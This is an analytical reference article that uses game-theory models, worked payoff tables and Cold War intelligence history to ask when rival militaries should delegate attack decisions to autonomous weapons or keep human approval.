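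This reply gets weaker as software speeds up the other stages. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) credits the Pentagon's Maven Smart System with making targeting decisions ten times faster. If software cut the 60 minutes in the example to 6, the 2-minute approval would take up a quarter of the 8-minute cycle. Software can't shorten a missile's flight or bring shells to the front, so it won't speed up everything tenfold. Still, a side that automates every stage except approval should expect approval to become the bottleneck.

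Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that automated war would run so smoothly. Today's AI needs plenty of good data, and it needs people who agree on what they want from it. Businesses can often supply both, but wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies change their behaviour on purpose, and governments argue about their aims. AI also works best when the thing it has learned changes slowly, so if it did speed up war, it would undermine one of the conditions it needs to work well.

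Lindsay revives an argument that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas wrote that military software becomes reliable only because people repair it in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Lindsay expects automation to make armed forces more dependent on people, because people must maintain the data, repair the systems and decide what they should predict.

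The war in Ukraine has weakened part of this argument. Drone makers there train small models on small datasets and keep updating them with images from the front, so scarce data and a changing enemy have been less of an obstacle than Lindsay's account suggests. He did, however, expect automation to work on narrow, well-defined tasks, which include steering a drone into a truck but not choosing where to attack next month. His doubts are therefore a stronger argument against fighting whole battles at machine speed than against automating a single engagement.

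A side that attacks faster also makes mistakes faster, and one faulty target library may be on hundreds of drones before anyone notices. Whether human approval is worth the delay depends on how many mistakes it prevents. Let *w* be the share of proposed attacks that are wrong, *c* the share of those that a reviewer stops, and *s* the share of good attacks that fail because of the delay. On average, approval prevents *wc* wrong attacks per proposal and loses (1 − *w*)*s* good ones. If *w* is 2 percent, *c* is 50 percent and *s* is 5 percent, then out of a thousand proposals the reviewer stops 10 wrong attacks, and 49 good ones fail because of the delay. Approval is then worthwhile if the harm from one wrong attack exceeds the benefit of about five good ones.

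For a parked launcher, *s* is close to zero and a side loses almost nothing by requiring approval, but for the 850-metre-per-second missile it is close to one. *c* matters just as much. If the reviewer is tired or trusts the computer too much and stops only 5 percent of the wrong attacks, approval prevents one wrong attack for every 49 good ones lost.

Even careful people with good information may have a low *c*. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place, and he authorised his men to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded in the incident. He thinks software that could flag contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be about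 to shoot or hanging out laundry. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

### Ways to lose less

A side that fears falling behind has several options short of full delegation. Some of these keep human judgement in name only. For the judgement to be real, a person must at some point know enough about the coming attack to refuse it and have time to do so.

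Warship crews can approve attacks in advance. Ousborne argued that crews facing fast missiles should set the rules beforehand instead of reacting in real time. In the system Whitely describes, operators enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic firing and then monitor what happens. An officer might, for example, let the ship fire for the next two hours at anything flying towards it below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. This is still delegation, but the officer has made a real judgement, since very few harmless objects fly like that. The approval becomes a formality if the officer signs the same settings every morning, or if the area is so large or busy that nobody can say what might enter it.

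A force can also delegate defence and keep human approval for attacks. In a planning scenario that Whitely retells, officers evaluate the targets and fire semi-automatically at first, then switch to fully automatic fire only for the last kills. People leave the final shots to the machine but still decide whether to attack anyone who isn't already attacking them. In *Swords and Shields*, Zachary Kallenborn writes that forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly for tactical defence of this kind. He adds that they can also protect an invading army.

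Earlier warning gives the officer more time. If an aircraft or another ship detects the 850-metre-per-second missile at 50 kilometres instead of 25, and passes the track on at once, the officer's 20 seconds take up 34 percent of the available time instead of 68. Ousborne cautions that no single improvement is enough, and that ships also need quicker reactions and faster interceptors. Changes in organisation may be cheaper. If a request to fire passes through three officers, removing the first two may save more time than removing the last, and keeps someone who can still refuse.

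A fibre-optic cable is the most thorough remedy for jamming because it leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that drones trailing such a cable now make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The pilot can watch the target until impact, so the cable doesn't weaken human judgement. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its choice shows that heavy jamming doesn't have to push a force into delegating decisions to its weapons. The cable does limit where a drone can fly, and it doesn't save time or reduce the number of pilots needed.

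Radio-controlled drones can sometimes get past a jammer without choosing their own targets. The VGI-9, a Ukrainian targeting kit, includes a kind of cruise control. When jamming disrupts the link, the pilot sets the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it comes out on the far side, where the pilot looks for a target. This keeps the decision with the pilot, but it doesn't help if the target is inside the jammed area.

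Decoys are easier to automate than guns because a mistake does little harm. Whitely writes that the Falklands war of 1982 showed how well chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that creates a false radar echo, can draw missiles away from ships. A ship that launches chaff in response to a friendly aircraft wastes only the chaff. On the *Stark*, an officer had to give permission to arm the countermeasure launchers with a minute left, and a navy could automate that step without letting a machine attack anything. Decoys can still do harm, though, because a missile that turns away from one ship may hit another.

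A side can also keep its approval process unchanged and make the opponent's machines less reliable, rather than speeding up its own. Lindsay expects adversaries to corrupt the data that military AI relies on, and to move the fighting to places and kinds of target it was not trained on. Kallenborn notes that stickers on a stop sign have misled a self-driving car, and that similar tricks could at worst make a weapon fire on its own side. He thinks this may favour defenders, who can more easily prepare the terrain to confuse an attacker's machines.

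But a defender can't be sure before the battle that a trick will work, and manufacturers adapt. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their software and retrain it to recognise new decoys and camouflage. A weapon diverted by a decoy may still hit something, so an army that parks fake tanks beside a village puts the villagers at risk.

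## Does the adversary's choice change the best reply?

The adversary's choice does not change the best reply if the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each will serve a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. The first two bakers are in the same position, because both open on Sundays and earn less than if both had stayed closed.

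*My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics* (Brecher, Niemi and Hill, 2016) applied the idea to armed robots. Two US Army colonels, one retired, and an Army War College professor wrote it. In their game, two combatants choose between full autonomy and human control. Neither likes full autonomy, because people might lose control of the weapons. But an autonomous force would decide faster and could keep fighting without its networks, so a side that keeps human control may lose decisively to one that doesn't. Each side would rather risk losing control of its machines than lose the war. In the paper, human control includes any human intervention, even approving a weapon's release, so a commander who launches a Harpy might still be keeping human control by that definition.

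In a true prisoner's dilemma, learning what the adversary has chosen doesn't change the best reply. If spies proved that the adversary was keeping human control, a side would gain by delegating, and if they proved that the adversary had delegated, the side would lose less by delegating too. Brecher and colleagues are therefore mistaken to blame the dilemma on "imperfect information" and to expect players who know more about each other to cooperate much more often. Better information helps when the best reply depends on the adversary's choice. It can also help rivals who meet repeatedly and can punish each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union could during the arms control talks that Brecher and colleagues offer as evidence.

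Calling the choice a prisoner's dilemma implies that delegating is the better reply both to an adversary who keeps human control and to one who has delegated. Writers often support only one of these claims. Modern Diplomacy's *The Prisoner’s Dilemma of AI Militarism* (2025) warns that adversaries could exploit the gap if one side holds back, which supports only the claim about an adversary who has delegated. Others assume both. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, includes one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones, and labels it a prisoner's dilemma from the start.

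### Two tests

A small illustrative model, made for this reference, can separate the two claims. Its numbers are not measurements. Two similar rivals each choose between human control and delegation, and the outcome counts as zero if both keep human control. Let *a* be the advantage a side gains by delegating alone, and *l* the loss it suffers if only its adversary delegates. Let *c* be the harm to a side from its own delegation, including accidents, wrong targets and lost control. Let *e* be the added danger when both delegate, for instance because their machines may react to each other in a crisis.

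| This side's choice | Adversary keeps human control | Adversary delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 0 | −*l* |
| Delegate | *a* − *c* | −*c* − *e* |

If the adversary keeps human control, delegating is worth *a* − *c* and keeping human control is worth 0, so a side should delegate if *a* exceeds *c*. If the adversary has delegated, delegating is worth −*c* − *e* and keeping human control is worth −*l*, so a side should delegate if *l* exceeds *c* + *e*.

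The last cell contains no *a* because two equally fast forces have no tempo advantage over each other. Both bear the drawbacks of delegation and gain nothing, so both would prefer that neither had delegated. The assumption that they gain nothing suits weapons that help one side beat the other, but it suits a ship's automatic gun less well, because two navies whose guns shoot down missiles may both be safer than before.

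Although *a* and *l* both come from the difference in speed, they need not be equal. A government that only wants to keep its territory gains little from being able to win a war quickly, but it may lose everything if it is defeated.

### Four games

Suppose first that delegation brings a large advantage at a small cost, with *a* = 4, *l* = 5, *c* = 1 and *e* = 2. Each table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

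| Prisoner's dilemma | Adversary keeps human control | Adversary delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 0 | −5 |
| Delegate | 3 | −3 |

Delegating is better whether or not the adversary delegates, so it is the dominant strategy. Both sides therefore delegate and each gets −3, although each would have got 0 if neither had delegated. Two armies fighting in an empty desert under heavy jamming might be in this position.

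Now suppose the advantage of going first is small (*a* = 1) and the loss from falling behind is large (*l* = 6), with *c* = 2 and *e* = 2.

| Stag hunt | Adversary keeps human control | Adversary delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 0 | −6 |
| Delegate | −1 | −4 |

A side that delegates first gains 1 but loses 2 to accidents, so it should not delegate if its adversary hasn't. If its adversary has delegated, it should do the same, because delegating gives it −4 and holding back gives it −6. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which neither side delegates and one in which both do.

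The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which the political scientist Robert Jervis uses to describe relations between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who all stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everybody likes stag better than rabbit, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will. Jervis points out that in a prisoner's dilemma, players have an offensive reason to defect as well as this defensive one. In the model, the defensive reason is that *l* exceeds *c* + *e*, and the offensive reason is that *a* exceeds *c*.

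Much of what Brecher and colleagues wrote describes a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. They call full autonomy unappealing, and they mainly fear keeping human control when the other player doesn't. If the game is a stag hunt, they are right that better information would help. But their advice that the United States acquire a working capability of its own becomes risky, because an adversary who concluded from the new weapons that the United States had delegated would have a reason to delegate that it lacked before.

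*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the same side in a similar dispute about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that a race to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, because the technology is so dangerous. That argument is harder to make about weapons, because a drone that attacks the wrong radar does its owner much less harm than an uncontrolled superintelligence might. So *c* is smaller, and *a* is more likely to exceed it.

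In the third case, where *a* = 4, *l* = 3, *c* = 1 and *e* = 5, mutual delegation is the worst outcome.

| Chicken | Adversary keeps human control | Adversary delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 0 | −3 |
| Delegate | 3 | −6 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other to see who will swerve first. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with the order of the two worst outcomes reversed. A driver who knows that the other won't swerve should swerve. Likewise, a side whose adversary has delegated should hold back, because it loses 3 by holding back and 6 by delegating too. Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) similarly treats a powerful system that its owner doesn't fully control as a reason to think twice before escalating.

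Brecher and colleagues also assume this game without naming it. They write that America's ability to fight with autonomous weapons is what would most likely persuade its adversaries not to use them or invest heavily in them. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that ability could not persuade them, because an adversary would delegate no matter what America did.

Finally, let delegation bring a small advantage and considerable danger, with *a* = 1, *l* = 3, *c* = 2 and *e* = 4.

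| Human control is dominant | Adversary keeps human control | Adversary delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 0 | −3 |
| Delegate | −1 | −6 |

A side should now keep human control even if its adversary has delegated. Its payoff falls from 0 to −3, but matching the adversary would lower it further. These payoffs might apply to a patrolled border that villagers cross every day, where few targets move fast and a mistaken shot could start a war.

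### Moving first and moving second

So far we have assumed that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The result can change if one side visibly chooses first and can't reverse that choice.

| Game | Both choose at once | One side visibly chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both delegate (−3 each) | Both delegate (−3 each) |
| Stag hunt | Both keep human control (0 each) or both delegate (−4 each) | Both keep human control (0 each) |
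| Chicken | One delegates (3) and the other holds back (−3), but either could be the one | The first delegates (3) and the second holds back (−3) |
| Human control is dominant | Both keep human control (0 each) | Both keep human control (0 each) |

In the stag hunt, whoever moves first knows that the other will copy the choice. The first mover gets 0 if it keeps human control and −4 if it delegates, so it keeps human control. In chicken, the first mover can delegate, knowing that the other will then keep human control. A government that believes it is playing chicken will therefore want to delegate first, while one that believes it is in a stag hunt has good reason to show its rival that it is waiting.

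Jervis explains that a state that can survive being exploited for a while does not have to act at the same moment as its rival, and can choose after seeing what the rival does. American officials were in effect disagreeing about the size of *l* in the model when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first.

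A latent capability, such as the one Carns wants for Britain, can provide that margin. Suppose a side in the stag hunt keeps human control but can switch to delegation soon after its adversary does. If the adversary delegates, the side ends up a little below −4 because it switched late. If the adversary never delegates, the side gets 0 instead of −1. Waiting is worthwhile if the side can switch quickly and can tell when to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, waiting is less attractive because the side also gives up the 3 it could have had by delegating first. It then needs some other reason to wait, such as the hope of lasting cooperation.

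### What changes the game

There seem to be no public measurements of *a*, *l*, *c* or *e*, so anyone who says which game the two sides are playing is making a judgement about military facts. Modest changes in those facts can change the game. Each row of the table starts from the prisoner's dilemma above (4, 5, 1, 2) and changes one or two of its numbers for both sides.

| Change | New values | Delegate against human control? | Delegate against delegation? | Result |
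|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides only want to keep what they have | *a* = 0.5 | No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| Both sides put their drones on fibre-optic cables | *a* = 0.5, *l* = 2 | No | No | Human control is dominant |
| Both sides rush weapons out untested | *c* = 3.5 | Yes | No | Chicken |
| The fighting moves into a crowded city | *c* = 5 | No | No | Human control is dominant |
| Mutual delegation could set off a much larger war | *e* = 5 | Yes | No | Chicken |

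Both sides must act for the second row to apply. A side can reduce its own *l* by protecting its links, getting earlier warning or training its crews to approve attacks faster. It cannot reduce its own *a* that way, because *a* depends on how badly its adversary copes. If only one side protects its links, that side has less to fear but may still be tempted to delegate against an adversary whose pilots lose their signal.

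The best reply also depends on how much time delegation saves. In an hour-long strike, it saves so little that both *a* and *l* are close to zero, and even a small *c* makes human control dominant. Against a fast missile, *a* and *l* are large. A navy may therefore be right to delegate the defence of its ships but wrong to delegate its attacks on parked launchers, so no single game describes its whole force.

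The third row matters because belief in a race may itself raise *c*. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race, but warns that competitors who think there is may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. Doing so would weaken their argument for hurrying. Brecher and colleagues expect a race to make autonomous weapons more complex and humans more likely to lose control of them, which would also raise *c*, but they still recommend taking part.

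The game can change once a war starts, because part of *e* is the danger that two delegated forces will start one, and that danger is then gone. In the chicken example, if *e* falls from 5 to 1, then *l* (3) exceeds *c* + *e* (2), and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Ukraine and Russia may have reached that point, since they are already at war. Two navies that shadow each other in peacetime still have a war to avoid, so they shouldn't simply copy what armies do in Ukraine.

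### The security dilemma

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built one and Russia did not, Britain would gain "a considerable defensive advantage at considerable financial cost". If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The author therefore favoured building. Jervis noticed that the memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side would build. This omission strongly biased the analysis.

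The memorandum also omits the first of the two tests, which is whether the advantage of building alone was larger than the cost. If it was larger, Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma and the advice was sound, at least for a single decision. If it was smaller, Britain was in a stag hunt and should have found out what Russia meant to do before laying any track. The modern argument for matching often has the same gap. It compares delegating with being the only side that doesn't, and leaves out the case in which neither side does.

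The railway is an example of a *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This can happen even when neither side wants a war. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. Delegation creates the same dilemma when it speeds up weapons that can attack. Even if a state delegates only to avoid losing, it leaves its adversary facing −*l*.

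Jervis adds that governments make the dilemma worse when they assume that others know their intentions are peaceful. In 1949 an American senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any country that wasn't planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that none had, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. An adversary that objects to a state's autonomous weapons may be afraid of them, but a government that reasons as Acheson did would take the objection as proof of bad intentions.

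The severity of the dilemma depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and on whether a rival can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still feel safe |
| They look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

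A gun that can only shoot down incoming missiles belongs in or near the bottom row, though it can also protect an invading fleet. A drone that searches for targets belongs in the top row because it can attack a neighbour's launchers as well as an invader's. Software that lets a weapon switch between human control and delegation is even harder for outsiders to judge.

Whether autonomy will favour attack or defence is still uncertain. Defenders may find it easier to confuse machines, as Kallenborn suggests, but a faster attacker might overwhelm a defence before it can react. Before 1914, most European leaders wrongly believed that a quick attack would win, and built alliances, armies and mobilisation plans on that belief. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis thinks that if both sides had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead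 of the enemy's territory. Two states that overestimate the tempo advantage could likewise delegate because they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, when the true values of *a* and *l* would have let both keep human control.

### Two models of India and China

Arjun Uppal's 2026 monograph for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in New Delhi, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, uses two games to argue that such weapons push India and China towards escalation. Uppal assumes that both countries already have autonomous weapons and lets them choose between attacking first and defending, so neither game addresses whether to delegate.

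| India's choice | China defends | China pre-empts |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | India 2, China 2 | India 0, China 3 |
| Pre-empt | India 3, China 0 | India 1, China 1 |

With these payoffs, each side does better by pre-empting, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. But Uppal doesn't argue for the numbers, and his notes credit the outcomes to an introductory video lesson on game theory. In one place he gives India 1 instead of 0 when China attacks and India defends. With that payoff, India would do as well by defending as by pre-empting if it expected an attack.

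He then assumes that with autonomous weapons, India strikes back at once if China attacks, so India gets 1 instead of 0 and China gets 1 instead of 3. He concludes that escalation becomes more likely and even rational, but his revised payoffs imply the opposite. If China also retaliates at once when India attacks, a country that pre-empts always gets 1. A country that defends gets 2 if the other also defends and 1 if the other pre-empts. Defending is therefore never worse than pre-empting, and it is better when the other country defends.

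The second game has up to three moves. State 1 can accept the status quo or make a threat. If it threatens, State 2 can concede or escalate, and if State 2 escalates, State 1 must give up or go to war.

| Outcome | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 accepts the status quo | 0 | 0 |
| State 1 threatens, State 2 concedes | 1 | −2 |
| State 2 escalates, State 1 gives up | −2 | 1 |
| State 2 escalates, State 1 goes to war | −1 | −1 |

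Game theorists solve such games by *backward induction*, which means working backward from the last move. At that move, State 1 would choose war (−1) over giving up (−2). State 2 can foresee this, and would rather escalate (−1) than concede (−2). State 1 can therefore foresee that a threat would end in war (−1). Accepting the status quo gives it 0, so it accepts and there is no crisis.

Uppal works through nearly every step of this calculation but concludes that escalation is the default for both states. The payoffs could support that conclusion only if State 1 wrongly believed State 2 was more likely than not to concede, because a threat with equal chances of winning 1 and losing 1 is worth no more than the status quo. His monograph describes several ways autonomous weapons could cause such misjudgements or start fighting that neither government had chosen. But those dangers come from his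 account of the weapons rather than from the games, and the second game has the same payoffs with or without autonomy.

### Unequal rivals

Real rivals rarely have the same payoffs. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble in Europe because it was an island with a stable government, and could wait until an aggressor's aims were clear and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and might already have been in grave danger by the time it was sure of a threat. Jervis uses the two countries to show how much vulnerability matters, since *l* was large for Austria and small for Britain. A small country may likewise be right to match a powerful neighbour's delegation of combat decisions, when a distant ally facing the same adversary can accept the risk of keeping human control.

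But a state that feels safe because it is more powerful than all the others makes them feel less safe, and they may delegate as a result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. A state losing a conventional war could be similarly drawn to delegating single engagements, since it has more to gain from a sudden advantage and may worry less about widening a war it is already losing. How a state's position in a race affects the risks it takes is still poorly understood, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) described the question as not adequately studied.

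Rivals may also differ in how much they care about their weapons' mistakes. Brecher and colleagues, who quote Robert Work on authoritarian regimes, argue that America's adversaries have a different code of ethics and so worry less about the harm autonomous weapons do. In the model, such an adversary has a lower *c*. Suppose both sides have the same numbers as in the stag hunt, except that the adversary doesn't care about accidents at all, so its *c* is 0 instead of 2.

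| Careful side's choice | Ruthless side keeps human control | Ruthless side delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | Careful 0, ruthless 0 | Careful −6, ruthless 1 |
| Delegate | Careful −1, ruthless −6 | Careful −4, ruthless −2 |

The ruthless side is now better off delegating whatever the other side does. The careful side knows this and delegates too, though it would have kept human control if its rival were also careful. One side's indifference is therefore enough to leave both worse off than if neither had delegated.

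But matching a ruthless adversary isn't always the right reply. If the careful side has the payoffs from chicken instead, and its adversary will delegate whatever happens, it loses 3 by keeping human control and 6 by matching, so it should keep human control. Even if Carns is right that Britain's adversaries will not insist on human control, whether Britain should do the same depends on how *l* compares with *c* + *e* for Britain.

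## What if a side cannot tell whether its adversary has delegated?

A government may know how many drones its adversary owns, how far they fly and what they carry, but not whether a person approves each attack. In the games above, a side either saw its adversary's choice or chose at the same moment, but in practice it usually has to guess whether its adversary has delegated.

Altmann and Sauer write that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from the outside, because the difference can be a checkbox on an operator's screen. Even if a state let inspectors read its software, it could change the software back within minutes of their leaving. A semi-autonomous weapon may already be able to do everything itself, and wait for a person's "go" signal only because people chose to require one. ICRAC (2018), a committee of researchers who want limits on military robots,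 notes that making such a weapon fully autonomous could take only a software switch.

Delegation is harder to detect than the production of nuclear weapons, which requires cascades of centrifuges that outsiders can look for, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Some unmanned machines are even harder to judge, because outsiders may learn that they are military only when somebody uses them, according to *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power. Even an attack may not reveal who chose the target. Davidovic and Regan warn in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that an adversary may not know whether a weapon's behaviour reflects what any person intended.

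### Signs that might give delegation away

Intelligence officers can still look for indirect signs, such as how a force trains. If an army assigns two soldiers to fifty attack drones and never has them practise marking targets, it probably doesn't plan to have them approve each attack. But it may be short of pilots, or may plan to fly the drones a few at a time. Exercises are harder to interpret, because armies often stage them partly for foreign observers. A swarm that destroys a row of old trucks without any radio traffic looks autonomous, but someone may have entered the trucks' coordinates beforehand.

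A weapon's behaviour under jamming is probably the most useful sign of delegation, since no one can approve an attack over a dead link. But a drone that loses its signal and still hits a moving truck may have chosen the truck itself, or may have been following one that the pilot had already marked. Jamming also doesn't affect a drone on a fibre-optic cable, which a pilot steers all the way. An analyst would learn more from cases in which the link failed before any target came into view, but these will be rarer, and usually nobody on the ground knows exactly when the pilot lost the video feed.

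A captured drone shows what its hardware and software could do on the day of capture, but the adversary may update the software on its other drones the following week. Doctrine shows what officers are thinking about. A foreign reader could learn from the Pentagon's new targeting text, for example, that American planners foresee fully autonomous systems, but not whether any unit has one switched on. An intercepted order would be better evidence than either, though it might apply to only one brigade for one night.

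An adversary may delegate decisions to attack missiles but not vehicles, or delegate only where jamming is heavy. An analyst who reports a 40 percent chance that "the adversary has delegated" should therefore say which weapons and circumstances the estimate covers.

### How sure does a side need to be?

Let *p* be the probability that the adversary has delegated. In the four-case model, a side that keeps human control gets 0 if the adversary does the same and −*l* if it doesn't, so its expected value is −*pl*. A side that delegates gets *a* − *c* with probability 1 − *p* and −*c* − *e* with probability *p*. Its expected value is therefore *a* − *c* − *p*(*a* + *e*). Subtracting the first value from the second gives the rule. A side should delegate if

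*a* − *c* + *p*(*l* − *e* − *a*) > 0.

The first part, *a* − *c*, is the gain from delegating when the adversary keeps human control. The part in brackets is how much that gain changes if the adversary has delegated.

| Game | The rule with its numbers | Delegate when |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 − *p* > 0 | Always |
| Stag hunt | −1 + 3*p* > 0 | *p* is above one third |
| Chicken | 3 − 6*p* > 0 | *p* is below one half |
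| Human control is dominant | −1 − 2*p* > 0 | Never |

In the first and last games, a side can ignore intelligence about whether its adversary has delegated. In the other two, it needs that intelligence but should respond to it in opposite ways. In a stag hunt, a side delegates to avoid falling behind, so delegating makes sense when the adversary has probably delegated. In chicken, a side delegates to exploit an adversary's restraint, so delegating makes sense only when the adversary probably hasn't delegated.

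Suppose two allies face the same adversary and share all their intelligence. The one on the border has the stag hunt's payoffs, and the distant one has those of chicken. Both think there is a 25 percent chance that the adversary has delegated, so the border state keeps human control and the distant one delegates. Then they receive a report that the adversary's drones kept hitting trucks after losing their links. Their analysts judge that such a report would arrive 80 percent of the time if the adversary had delegated and 20 percent of the time if it had not. Out of 100 such situations, the adversary would have delegated in 25, and 20 of those would produce the report. It would have kept human control in the other 75, and 15 of those would also produce the report. The probability of delegation is now 20 out of 35, or 57 percent. The border state should therefore start delegating and its ally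 should stop, so the two may disagree about what to do even if both have read the report correctly.

The strength of the evidence matters as much as its direction. If the adversary's drones have good steering software, they might hit trucks 60 percent of the time after losing the link, even if pilots had chosen every target. The same report then raises the probability that the adversary has delegated only from 25 to 31 percent, and neither ally should change anything.

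### Assuming the worst

Officials who don't trust their estimate of *p* may prefer a rule that doesn't use it. *Worst-case reasoning* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimising regret* means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off a side ends up than if it had guessed correctly. In the stag hunt, a side that keeps human control against an adversary who has delegated gets −6 when it could have had −4, a regret of 2. A side that delegates unnecessarily gets −1 when it could have had 0, a regret of 1.

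| Rule | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, *p* = 25% | Keep human control (−1.5 against −1.75) | Delegate (0.75 against −0.75) |
| Worst case | Delegate (−4 against −6) | Keep human control (−3 against −6) |
| Smallest possible regret | Delegate (1 against 2) | A tie (3 against 3) |

In both games, planning for the worst case leads to the opposite choice from maximising expected value. In this model, either choice turns out worst when the adversary has delegated, so a side that plans for the worst acts as though *p* were 100 percent. Minimising regret gives the same answer as setting *p* to 50 percent. A side that uses either rule is therefore still assuming a probability, without stating it.

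People usually defend worst-case reasoning on the grounds that a state may never recover from losing a war. An expected-value calculation can account for this with a larger *l*. If *l* in the stag hunt were 60 instead of 6, the border state should delegate once *p* passed about 2 percent. Its officials could be almost as cautious as they liked without pretending to be certain that the adversary had delegated, and they could still decide against delegating if better evidence lowered *p* to 1 percent.

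In a stag hunt, two sides that both assume the worst will both delegate, even if neither wants an advantage, and each gets −4 when it could have had 0. Each side's intelligence services will then correctly report that the adversary has delegated, and the officials who assumed the worst will seem to have been right. Nobody will see the evidence against those officials, which is what the adversary would have done if their own side had held back. Altmann and Sauer expect this worst-case thinking to return between Russia and NATO as autonomous weapons spread. They note that Russia was reportedly alarmed when someone in the United States merely suggested using stealthy drones for missile defence.

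The same habit does less harm in chicken. Two sides that assume the worst both hold back and get 0 each, while two that are each sure the other is holding back both delegate and get −6. "Assume the worst" is therefore poor general advice, because it protects against a serious mistake in one game but means giving up an advantage in the other.

### The missile gap

American intelligence once badly overestimated a rival's weapons without quite assuming the worst. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, reports that by June CIA analysts had accepted the claim as fact in a paper. The defence secretary had already testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

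The analysts did look for contrary evidence. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviets had carried out about 25 test flights, not the 30 to 40 it had expected by then, and concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. The US Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959) therefore rejected the idea of a crash programme that would put 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and would not settle for deterring an attack. Parkinson and Potter compare the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

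| | Actual launchers | Board's forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The board's moderate forecast for 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. When new evidence arrived in September 1961, the US Intelligence Board's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too many. The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary that year, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the missile gap had been in America's favour. He thought the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith, with very little information.

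Parkinson and Potter trace the board's main error to a Soviet decision it didn't know about, to deploy only a few of the first, cumbersome missiles. The Soviets kept testing these missiles, and the analysts inferred from the tests, the strongest evidence available, that the Soviets would deploy many. An analyst who sees a rival test autonomous targeting month after month could make the same mistake, since the tests show that the rival is working on a capability but not that it has decided to use it. British analysts with very similar raw intelligence forecast these missiles more accurately because they started from different assumptions, although they did less well on shorter-range missiles.

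Khrushchev's boasts also show why a state's own claims are poor evidence. In chicken, a side gains if its adversary believes it has delegated, because the adversary will then hold back. In a stag hunt, it gains if the adversary believes it has not delegated. A government may therefore exaggerate or conceal its delegation, depending on which game it thinks it is in.

Delegation would be harder to check than the missiles were, because a photograph cannot show whether a drone's software waits for human approval. The Soviet launch sites were large, fixed complexes with their own railway spurs, so aerial and satellite photographs eventually helped to settle how many there were.

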